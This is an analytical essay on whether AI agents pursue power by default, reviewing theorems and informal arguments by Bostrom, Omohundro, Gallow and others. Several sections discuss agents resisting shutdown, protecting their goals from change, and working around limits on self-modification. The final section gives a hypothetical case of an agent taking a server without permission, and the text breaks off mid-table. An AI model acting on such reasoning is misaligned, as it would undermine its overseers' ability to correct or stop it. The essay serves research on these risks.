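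Lewandowski and colleagues add that the world may need several steps to carry out one step of the agent. This can limit the value of having more options. In an invented example, an agent has to examine an outcome to learn its reward, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Each examination takes time, which reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05, and the agent decides beforehand how many outcomes to examine. If it examines k outcomes and takes the best, its average payoff is k/(k+1) − 0.05k, which is highest, at 0.60, when k is three or four. A branch with forty outcomes is therefore worth no more to the agent than a branch with four.

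The objective that Lewandowski and colleagues study is "interactivity". Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence. The interactivity of an agent over the next T steps is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable.

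Their first theorem bounds an agent's maximum interactivity in terms of its capacity C, which depends on the size of its internal state. The maximum lies between αC and C, up to constants, for some fraction α below 1. For their main theorem, they replace program length with prediction error. The agent's score is then the error of a predictor frozen at its present state minus the error of one that keeps learning. The theorem states that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning.

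Part of this result follows from the definition. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are the same and the score is zero. The rest of the argument is that a policy that stops changing becomes predictable, so further learning no longer improves the predictions. Neither point applies to an arbitrary goal. For example, a robot rewarded for staying on one square can stop learning as soon as it gets there.

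The experiments remove the outside world. The agent sees only its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next action, while a linear predictor tries to learn what it will do. A deep linear network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers, sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave of actions. Interactivity rose considerably when the network was made deeper and slightly when it was made wider. A standard nonlinear network (with ReLU units) collapsed and produced actions without predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other goal-directed behaviour. Their experiments do not test this, since the agents have no other goal and no outside world to act on.

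### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea as joint AIXI. Its agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent's behaviour together with everything else, and updates them on its own actions as well as its percepts. The agent follows an "embedded best response", the policy with the highest expected reward when each action counts as evidence about which universe the agent is in.

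Their results require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's prior gives some weight to the actual universe. This is hard to arrange when several such agents meet. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, which may give it a new best policy that is missing from the first agent's list, and so on. Joint AIXI fails the condition because its own behaviour is not among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use that same predictor, and prove that it exists. This idealised predictor ranges over all computable universes, so these agents model themselves but are not small.

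The actual universe also depends on the agent in a way that an ordinary environment does not. Changing the agent's prior or planning method changes what it does, and so changes the universe that its beliefs are supposed to match.

The difference from ordinary game theory appears when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's move as independent of its own always defects. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the present round. Each initially assigns some probability to the other being its copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, each agent cooperates when it thinks the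 other is more likely than not to be its copy.

Suppose the agents initially assign a 30 per cent probability to being copies of each other. Suppose also that half of the policies, weighted by the prior, defect in the first round, and a quarter defect in both of the first two. Both agents defect in the first two rounds. Their matching moves are evidence that they are copies, so the probability rises to about 46 per cent after one round and 63 per cent after two. They cooperate from the third round on. If their initial belief that they are copies is too weak, they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a strong initial belief on grounds of simplicity, since describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones.

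Their general theorems show that in repeated games where everyone sees every move, such agents come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. If the agents all have the same beliefs, their behaviour also approaches an equilibrium based on a common account of how their policies depend on one another. A version of the first result holds when agents see only part of what happens.

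These equilibria rule out very little behaviour in general environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic and so, like AIXI at the edge of the cliff, never test that belief. An agent that hoards resources and one that leaves them alone can both be in equilibrium, so we can't predict which an agent will do without knowing its beliefs.

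### What "most goals" could mean for these agents

In *Embedded Agency*, the embedded agent Emmy has no optimal policy, so the claim that most goals make a particular action optimal has no meaning for her until someone specifies what her other actions would have led to. We can still count how many goals lead a particular program to take each action, but the five-and-ten agent shows that this count may reflect how the program is written.

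Other frameworks still define an optimum, but relative to something different. Orseau and Ring's model has a best initial program for each goal, so we could ask whether most of these programs gather resources. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Having so few assumptions would also make it hard to prove that most of the programs gather resources, since they don't guarantee that one program's possible futures contain a copy of another's.

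For joint AIXI, "optimal" means best according to the agent's beliefs. Its reward arrives as part of the percept, so to vary the goal we would have to let goals assign values to observations instead. The agent would then have the same beliefs under every goal, and so expect the same futures from each action. The swap argument of Turner and colleagues applies if the futures expected after one action contain a copy of those expected after another. Exact copies are likely to be rare, because the prior gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and two similar branches need not be equally simple to describe. Any result about most goals would also concern the options the agent expects to have, and a joint AIXI that had failed to learn its environment could be wrong about those. Goals that depend on the whole history would bring back the problem of the complete log, because the history records every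 action.

In the big world, there is a best agent of any given size, because only finitely many agents of that size fit in a finite region. The world has infinitely many states, so a claim about "most goals" would need a distribution over reward functions, but Lewandowski and colleagues study only one objective. Their result closest to a claim about power is the capacity theorem, which implies that a sufficiently larger agent can achieve more interactivity. The bounds guarantee this only when capacity grows by a factor of more than about 1/α, or tenfold if α is 0.1. The theorem compares agents of different sizes and does not show that any agent would act to enlarge itself.

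The embedded best response of Meulemans and colleagues is likewise optimal relative to beliefs, so we can again hold the beliefs fixed and vary the goal. The choice that most goals favour may then depend on whether the agent thinks it has a copy. Suppose two agents each choose between a left room with one outcome and a right room with two. The rewards for these outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If both agents go right, they block the door and get nothing. An agent that is sure the other will go left goes right for two thirds of goals. Now suppose that, whichever room it chooses, the agent gives probability p to the other being an exact copy with the same goal, and otherwise expects the other to go left. Going right is worth only 1 − p times the better of the two outcomes, so the share of goals that favour it is (2/3)(1 − p). Once p exceeds 1/4, most goals favour the room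 with fewer options.

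## What a proof for such environments would need

Each failure so far involved a single change, such as a closed passage, a wary partner or a ninth state. Real environments combine these changes, and no published theorem appears to cover the combination. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* listed three settings where researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals that fit the training data, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. All three settings have a fixed set of states.

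A proof for a world that changes, grows and contains the agent would need:

1. outcomes, or features of outcomes, that keep their meaning as the world grows;
2. a justified weighting of goals;
3. an order on options that still holds when the rules change and other agents respond;
4. a decision procedure that the agent could actually run;
5. a rule for what counts as the same agent over time.

### Features that keep their meaning

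An agent whose goal uses one set of concepts may later describe the world with another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is guaranteed to carry over. They compare two models that make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

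- mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂.

The temperature of a gas comes close, because we can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can infer almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of a distant one.

If Λ is a natural latent, anyone can compute it from the hidden variables of any other model that fully explains the link between X₁ and X₂. This is because Λ can be computed from either quantity alone, and all the information the two share passes through those hidden variables. Conversely, a concept that can be computed from the hidden variables of every such model must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because another modeller could use either one as the hidden variable.

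The theorem allows for small errors. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, both batches usually have the same majority. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

In a growing world, the two models could be an agent's old and new descriptions of its surroundings. But natural latents need not exist, and an exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given some constraint that always holds between them. The two models must also agree about the observables, and they may stop agreeing if the rules change. Finally, the theorem preserves old concepts but doesn't determine how the agent values new ones.

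### Goals, options and the agent itself

Counting an orbit gives every rearranged goal the same weight. Krakovna and Kramar restrict the count to rearranged goals that stay within an allowed set, and a weighting could instead count some goals less without excluding them. Suppose each goal that favours A has n partners that favour B, no two goals share a partner, and each partner is at least 1/r times as likely as the original. The total weight of goals favouring B is then at least n/r times that of goals favouring A. With nine partners, goals favouring B have at least as much total weight as long as r is at most 9. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability, a partner can then be at most about three bits longer than the original. Specifying which two states to swap could alone take more than that.

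*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that predictions often require information about the process that produced the agent's goals. An agent that rates most outcomes about equally will want control over the few exceptions, while one that rates half of them good and half bad will mainly want to end up in the good half. We would therefore need evidence about the goals that training produces.

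Tarsney's inclusion order could handle changing rules but not agents who respond. To allow for responses, we could compare what the agent can achieve with each set of options after others have reacted to those options. A proof would then have to show when an agent with more options can still achieve everything it could with fewer.

A proof could assume that the agent's decision procedure is retargetable instead of optimal, although nobody has shown that a large trained system is retargetable. Identity is harder to handle. Orseau and Ring's model follows whatever program the environment leaves in the agent's place, so we can evaluate outcomes without deciding whether it is still the same agent. But to claim that an agent *keeps* its resources, we have to specify who owns them after an update. We could credit a budget to the original agent if its successor would spend it on the same goal. This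 test is difficult to apply when updates are small. If each one changes 1 per cent of the agent's choices, no single update looks like a replacement, but a hundred of them could change every choice.

### Retargeting features instead of states

Turner and Tadepalli's result covers the version of Montezuma's Revenge that rewards items instead of screens. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while one who leaves can also finish with just a sword, a torch or an amulet. For each goal that favours staying, swapping the key's coefficient with each of the other three items' coefficients gives three goals that favour leaving, so at least three times as many goals favour leaving as staying.

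They state the result for all coefficients but prove it only for positive ones. They also note that retargetability fails for a learner that stays in the first room when every coefficient is zero, because no permutation changes the all-zero goal. This exception matters more in a growing world, because a goal that concerns only undiscovered features has a zero coefficient for every feature on the present list.

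The argument can be extended to a growing list of states. Let A_t and B_t be the sets of feature combinations that two branches offer at stage t, and let φ swap some of the features. Assume that no coefficient is negative and that the agent takes the best combination available. Suppose that for every x in A_t, something in B_t is at least as good as φ(x) on every feature. If a goal favours A, swapping its coefficients gives

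B after ≥ A before > B before ≥ A after

At least as many goals then favour B as favour A at that stage, however many states there are. B can match A without copying it exactly. For example, if A offers speed 3 and strength 1, B can offer speed 1 and strength 4. If A then gains an outcome with speed 3 and strength 2, B needs one with speed of at least 2 and strength of at least 3 to keep the guarantee.

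Researchers still need to show that discoveries will keep meeting this condition and that a trained system responds to the swap. They could test the system's response by training it repeatedly, rewarding different items each time, and checking whether it goes somewhere else.

### Competition for nearby variables

Another approach, proposed on an AI alignment forum, starts from the physics of the environment and uses a real-time strategy game as its example. Given enough time, players in such a game can build, move or destroy almost anything, so what they can do much later depends mainly on a few resource counts. Players with different long-term plans will therefore compete for the same resources.

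Let X be the nearby variables that an agent can set and Y the distant ones. The proposal needs three premises:

- X affects Y only through a summary f(X), which is much smaller than X;
- the agent's goal u concerns only Y;
- agents with different goals need the same parts of f(X), and they cannot all have them.

Given the first two, the expected utility of setting X to x is

Σ u(y) × P(y | f(x)), summed over all y

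This is the same for any two settings with the same summary, so the agent has no reason to care about the other details of X, whatever its distant goal. It may not care about the summary either, if it values every reachable outcome equally.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* describes how such summaries might arise. Take a chain of variables M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, each depending only on the one before. Information about M₀ can be lost along the chain but not regained. If M₂ carries as much information about M₀ as M₁ does, then any two values of M₁ and M₂ that can occur together give the same probabilities for M₀. For example, if players in a game of telephone garble the words of a message but always repeat a number in it correctly, only the number reaches the last player. Wentworth and Lorell give a related example, in which one part of a system's state almost certainly stays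 fixed over many steps while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The fixed part should then be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last.

These results concern information, but the proposal concerns control. For example, you can read the day's headline on any copy of a newspaper, and once you know it, the smudges on one copy don't help you predict those on another. The headline is therefore a natural latent, but changing it on one copy doesn't change it on the others. A proof would need P(y | f(x)) to describe what happens when an agent *sets* X.

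The summary may also be large. If a world's laws are reversible, no information is ever lost, and f(X) is small only for an agent that can't track the details. An agent might also change f by laying a cable that carries details that would otherwise be lost. The telephone theorem covers only a single chain, but two agents' goals may lie at the ends of different chains that preserve different information.

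A proof would need a separate argument to show that agents compete for power. If the total amount of fuel is fixed, one agent's share reduces what is left for others. But one farmer might care about the volume of a river and another only about its temperature, so they need not compete over it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who all defer so readily that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's.

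Even where agents compete, they may not want to accumulate anything. Someone who wants a distant valley to stay dry needs control of the dam but has no use for more water. The proposal therefore seems better suited to predicting struggles over control than to predicting hoarding.

### A conditional theorem, in outline

The following is a sketch, not an established theorem, and it does not come from the literature. An agent chooses between a larger and a smaller stock of a resource. A weighting μ spreads a total weight of 1 over possible goals. For each goal w, let D(w) be the value of the larger stock minus that of the smaller one. We can split it into three parts:

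D(w) = G(w) − C(w) + N(w)

G is the advantage of the larger stock when we count only known outcomes and assume that other agents behave the same either way. C is what the agent loses because others respond to the larger stock. N is what new outcomes add to the value of the larger stock, minus what they add to that of the smaller one. Suppose that

1. resources stay usable: G(w) ≥ 0 for every goal;
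2. holding them provokes no response that outweighs their use: C(w) ≤ max(G(w), 0) for every goal;
3. new outcomes do not systematically favour the smaller stock: μ(N < 0) ≤ μ(N > 0).

Then at least half of the weighted goals favour the larger stock, counting ties.

Usability and the limit on responses together ensure that G − C is never negative. A goal can therefore do better with the smaller stock only if N is negative, and every goal with a positive N does better with the larger one. So

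μ(D < 0) ≤ μ(N < 0) ≤ μ(N > 0) ≤ μ(D > 0)

Without usability, the conclusion can fail for every goal. Suppose the larger stock is ten units of fuel that a new rule may make worthless, and the smaller is four units that the rule can't affect. If the value of usable fuel is proportional to its quantity under every goal, then the smaller stock is better under every goal once the larger stock's chance of staying usable falls below 40 per cent.

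If we treat the option to "take" as the larger stock, the trust game shows what happens without the limit on responses. The agent would gain 1 from the option if the partner still invested, but it loses 2 because the partner refuses, so D is −1.

The clause about new outcomes fails if the agent has the smaller stock because it used some of the larger one for research. As with the earlier experiments, the result depends on how many outcomes the research creates and how many it closes off. If it closes off one of two known outcomes and creates three, the smaller stock is strictly better for three fifths of goals and the larger for one fifth. If it creates only one, the two shares are equal, so the conclusion can hold even when the clause fails. The clause is more plausible when discoveries require having a large stock than when they require using it up.

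Tarsney quotes Gallow's objection that if we define power as free of costs, proving that it is useful becomes easy and uninteresting. The sketch is vulnerable to this objection because much of its conclusion is built into its conditions. But someone could investigate usability and other agents' responses in a given environment, and the conditions make clear which facts would overturn the result.

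The sketch also ranks the stocks by how well they serve a goal. To predict what an agent will do, we would still need a decision procedure that follows that ranking and a rule for who owns the stock later. Even then, we would know only the sign of D, and an agent deciding whether to take a risk for the larger stock also needs to know the size of D. Suppose the larger stock is worth 0.6 to the agent, the smaller is worth 0.5, and a failed attempt to get the larger one leaves the agent with 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in six. Tarsney thinks the most interesting quantity to calculate is how likely agents are to seek power when success is doubtful and failure would leave them worse off, but leaves this to future work.

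## The informal arguments and their unstated assumptions

The first arguments for instrumental convergence were informal, with no states, rewards or counts of goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published as a conference paper in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return helps most people achieve their goals, but nobody would call it a drive.

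Bostrom combines convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system might care only about counting grains of sand, so designers can't rely on intelligence to make it benevolent. They might still be able to predict some of the steps it would take towards its goal.

Omohundro and Bostrom both assume that the system has goals and chooses actions that it expects to serve them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that existing technology performs many tasks without wanting anything, and asks why more intelligent technology should be different. He sets that doubt aside to examine what would follow if the system did have goals.

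### Staying in operation

The argument for self-preservation has three premises:

1. The agent has a goal that concerns the future.
2. In many situations, it can do more for that goal if it is still running.
3. It recognises what would help its goal and acts accordingly.

Many agents will therefore try to stay in operation, even if they place no value on survival itself.

The argument requires a goal that extends beyond the moment of shutdown. An agent that has to record a glacier's movement for fifty years has a reason to avoid shutdown next week, but an agent that has to translate a page in the next ten seconds does not.

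An agent's reason to resist shutdown also depends on whether anything else would pursue its goal. If a lone probe beyond Jupiter stops, its mission ends, but an agent with copies elsewhere has less reason to keep itself running. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that software agents might duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills so freely that they would resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. For such agents, survival would mostly mean that something continues to pursue the goal.

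### Keeping the same goal

The argument for goal preservation can do without a lasting individual:

1. The agent judges the future by the goal it has now.
2. It will do more for that goal later if it still has it.
3. It can foresee changes to its goal and prevent them.

The agent therefore has a reason to prevent such changes. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal is not irrational. Even if this is right, an agent that meets the first premise has something to lose by abandoning its goal.

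The second premise holds for a paperclip maker whose owners plan to make it care about staples instead, but it fails in one of Gallow's examples. Sia, his name for a superintelligent agent, wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press only the right button, and pressing the right button restores her original desire. If she refused to let her goal change, she could never press the left button.

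Bostrom gives four reasons why an agent might change its own goal. Other agents may be able to read the goal and refuse to deal with anyone who has it, as in the trust game. They may also simply prefer the agent to have a different goal. The agent may want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Finally, part of a goal may take more resources to store than it is worth. For example, a delivery robot short of memory might delete its preferences about parcels on the Moon. People sometimes knowingly accept such changes. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't care much for children now.

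Bostrom also mentions in a footnote that an agent may have to translate its goal into new terms when its picture of the world changes. In an open-ended environment this could happen repeatedly, and some of the old concepts may have no counterpart in the new picture.

### Self-improvement

In the published paper, Omohundro (2008) argues roughly as follows:

1. A system can alter its own software or hardware.
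2. Some alterations would help it meet its goals over its entire future.
3. Because these benefits last forever, they can be huge.
4. The system looks ahead and takes the actions that it believes are most likely to meet its goals.

He concludes that almost all AIs will have drives towards self-knowledge and self-improvement.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. An improvement that costs 10 units now and yields 1 at every later step is worth making if the discount rate γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the improvement faces the same 5 per cent risk per step as the stored resource in the earlier example, γ must be above about 0.957. Some goals leave no time for improvement. Gallow notes that if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, enhancing her own mind first would delay the milk.

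Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He expects a much narrower group than almost all AIs to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. It consists of agents that have a fairly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, because success could allow them to shape the whole future.

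Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a system that feels nauseous whenever it tries to change its source code. It could build other agents to run the modified code, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. The example treats the nausea as an obstacle between the system and its goal. If the system's goal included remaining unmodified, and it counted building other agents and adding layers as modifications, it would have no reason to look for a workaround. But designers would have to define "modification" broadly enough to cover methods that nobody has invented.

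### Gathering resources

Bostrom's argument about resources needs the most premises:

1. With mature technology, matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal would benefit at least slightly from more of them.
3. Acquiring more becomes very cheap.
4. No rival can prevent the agent from acquiring them.

He concludes that a very wide range of goals would lead a "singleton", an agent with no serious opposition, to acquire resources without limit. Such an agent could colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching just one probe that copies itself.

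Electricity fits the first premise because it can run a computer, light a greenhouse or purify water. Concert tickets, by contrast, have one use, which ends with the concert. Bostrom's claim concerns basic resources, but these can also lose their value if the agent cannot keep them usable until it needs them.

The second premise clearly holds for calculating the digits of π, a task that never ends. Bostrom thinks it can also hold for a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips, because after making them the agent could use extra resources to check its count again and again. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an undetected mistake, and each check halves it. If checking has no relevant downside, as Bostrom's example assumes, the agent always has a reason to check again. But if each check carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruining the paperclips, perhaps because it annoys their owner, the agent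 should stop after six checks.

Bostrom argues that even an agent that discounts the future would keep expanding, because discounting reduces the present value of the resources a later probe would use as well as its benefits. He allows that the two discounts may differ by a constant factor, but that factor can determine whether a launch is worthwhile. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and returns 100 units after a thousand steps. At γ = 0.99, the return is worth about 0.004 units at launch. The agent would never launch a probe, however long it waited, because the return would always come a thousand steps after launch. The argument therefore still requires the agent to have a long horizon, even if expansion takes few resources.

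The fourth premise would hold on an uninhabited asteroid, where there is nobody to bargain with or to retaliate. It is less plausible for a chip factory that depends on suppliers and engineers. If an agent seized the factory, the machines might sit idle, whereas if it paid for chips, it would keep receiving them. Bostrom acknowledges that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack cheap technology or compete with others of similar power. He says we do not yet fully understand the strategic considerations for an agent that is uncertain whether it has powerful rivals.

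### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's conclusion depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing doesn't always work as the baseline. Suppose that Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines and concludes that we should compare actions in pairs and say that one action *rather than another* promotes a goal.

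The claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete, because it doesn't name the alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none plausibly does promote almost any goal. But this is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two options, and a basic income for AI systems could ensure that it never does. Sharadin denies the much more worrying claim that extreme resources promote almost every goal better than moderate ones do. Someone who wants a stick of gum now can buy it as surely with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with extreme wealth.

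Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this view, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but acquiring a power station promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves power stations.

Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips is the natural counterexample to the stick of gum. A buyer who wants gum "right now" has no time to check endlessly, but a buyer without a deadline does. Whether moderate resources are enough therefore depends on the deadline and on how much the agent loses by further effort, as well as on how modest the goal sounds.

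Sharadin gives two answers for open-ended goals such as calculating π. The first is that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. This may not be very reassuring if people choose open-ended goals for their systems, and a company could easily ask an AI system to raise its profits without saying when to stop. The second is that even when it would be better to *have* more resources, trying to get them may be harder and riskier than settling for less. This is convincing for an agent of limited ability in a crowded world, but much less so for Bostrom's singleton, which has no opponents and can expand with little effort.

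### Drawing goals at random

Gallow tests the informal thesis by drawing Sia's desires at random. Each possible world satisfies them to some degree, which is its value. He assumes that the values of different worlds are independent, have the same expected value, and are each as likely to fall a given amount above it as below it. Sia then maximises expected utility.

In any one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, even when the choice is between seizing a power station and leaving it alone. But the main reason to want a power station is that its owner can decide later how to use the electricity, and a one-off decision leaves out those later choices.

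If there are three or more acts and all the values come from the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and another leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. The second act's expected utility is an average of four values, so it varies only half as much and is less likely to be the highest. Gallow sees no reason to think this bias favours resources or technology. It may even count against self-improvement, since Sia cannot easily predict what she would choose with a different mind.

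Sequences of decisions produce two further biases. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and must either take the day's prize or wait for the next. If their values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the first prize is the best in only one case out of ten, so she waits in the other nine. She is also biased towards keeping her desires. In Gallow's example, she will later choose between *a* and *b*, but if she changes her desires now, she is certain to choose *a*. Keeping her desires therefore allows two of the three possible outcomes, so with independent draws she keeps them in two cases out of three.

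Gallow points out that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. He also doubts that a bias towards more choices would make Sia eliminate humanity, because other agents tend to force decisions on us, and a world without them might contain fewer choices.

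A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If she can play at most five times, she has six plans, and five of them start with roulette. If she commits to a plan in advance and is equally likely to choose any of them, she will probably play. However, this example depends on the safe option leaving her nothing more to decide. Outside such games, staying alive usually brings more decisions. Gallow also describes a bias against leaving things to chance, and roulette leaves more to chance, so his biases can conflict. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that he had no idea which would be stronger in the case they were discussing.

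His results undermine the claim that instrumental reasoning alone makes catastrophe the default outcome, but they do not show that an agent with random desires would be safe. He proves that if Sia has *n* acts to choose from, she chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. So if one of three acts would kill everyone, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing it.

That bound assumes that each possible world includes the act Sia chose, and that she may care which act it was. Gallow defends the assumption by arguing that a real agent might, for example, resent time taken away from calculating π. But the assumption brings back the problem of the complete log of actions, since many of the desires he counts would concern how an outcome came about.

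### From useful to catastrophic

Joe Carlsmith's argument places convergence within a larger case for existential risk. Thorstad restates it as six claims about what will be true by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
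4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it. Convergence supports the third and fourth. If power helps with most goals, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek it. Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", in a passage quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

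Thorstad objects that usefulness is only the first of three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

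Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow says becoming a billionaire would be useful to him but not worth the time and the risk of failure. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors, since they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

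Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much lower costs in acquiring power. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about costs that come from an agent's scruples, which need not fade as it becomes more capable. It is less convincing about the risk of failure, because a more capable agent could carry out the same plan with a better chance of success, whatever it wanted.

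Thorstad then considers whether misalignment could make the pursuit of power catastrophic. An agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but poses little threat to humanity. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that enough of it could outweigh any harm. The known examples of misalignment are much milder. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

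Thorstad argues that such failures become less likely as systems gain broader knowledge. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is evidence that the model understood the moral reasons, but under the orthogonality thesis a system can understand them without being motivated by them. Thorstad acknowledges that a misaligned agent would have reason to conceal its goals, so its answers to such questions are weak evidence of what it would do. He has a stronger case that small errors in a system's goals do not by themselves imply catastrophic ones.

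Tarsney connects convergence to risk with a more modest premise. If agents seek power by default, designers will at least find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency. He describes three ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might then lead to catastrophe. The agent's success might leave humanity powerless, the agent might use its power to achieve a disastrous final goal, or the best means of gaining power might themselves be disastrous. He is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, since alignment may turn out to be manageable. His premise supports testing for power-seeking before deployment, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

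### How far informal arguments can reach

A defender of the informal arguments can say that they apply where the theorems cannot. A sailor packing for an unmapped coast can have good reason to take rope without listing its possible uses. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments likewise need no list of states, and Bostrom's exceptions cover agents who read one another's goals, which Turner and colleagues' model leaves out. Adding a new outcome can overturn a majority in an orbit, but it does not invalidate the informal reasoning in the same way.

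This is an advantage, but it makes the conclusion less precise. Bostrom claims that certain means help with "a wide range" of goals and situations, and a wide range need not be a majority. He can support the claim with varied examples, but to say that a particular system will *probably* seek resources, he would need to know which goals and situations are likely. He also warns that even when we can predict a superintelligence's instrumental aims, we may not be able to predict how it would pursue them.

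Of the four drives, goal preservation depends least on the contested assumptions. A goal can survive the loss of any particular machine, and the argument for preserving it does not assume that resources keep their value or that the agent gains more by theft than by trade. It does assume that the agent has an unfinished goal, judges the future by that goal, and is not offered a large enough reward for changing it. Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list, also finds goal preservation the most plausible item on it. The argument for staying in operation further assumes that nothing else would do the agent's work as well. The argument for self-improvement assumes that the benefits last long enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to get them, and that the improved agent still acts on the old goal.

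Unlimited resource acquisition depends on the most assumptions, and the argument for catastrophe relies on it more than on the other three. Goal preservation can still cause serious trouble without unlimited resource acquisition. Gallow notes that an agent that wants to keep its desires may be unwilling to let people shut it down to change them.

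## What agents have done in open environments

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. These agents work in settings where nobody has listed every state or action, and their goals come from written instructions instead of reward functions. When one of them resists shutdown or takes access it was not given, there are at least four possible explanations:

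- **instrumental incentive:** keeping more options open helps with its goal, as in the theorems;
- **task completion:** it removes whatever is blocking its present task;
- **imitation:** it continues a kind of story that it learned from human writing;
- **habit:** training rewarded similar behaviour, and the agent repeats it whether or not it helps.

A hypothetical experiment shows how these explanations could be told apart. An agent has to write a report and could take over a spare server without permission. The table gives a rough prediction for each explanation.

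| Version of the experiment | Instrumental incentive | Task completion | Imitation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs the server now | Takes it | Takes it | Depends on the story | Takes it |
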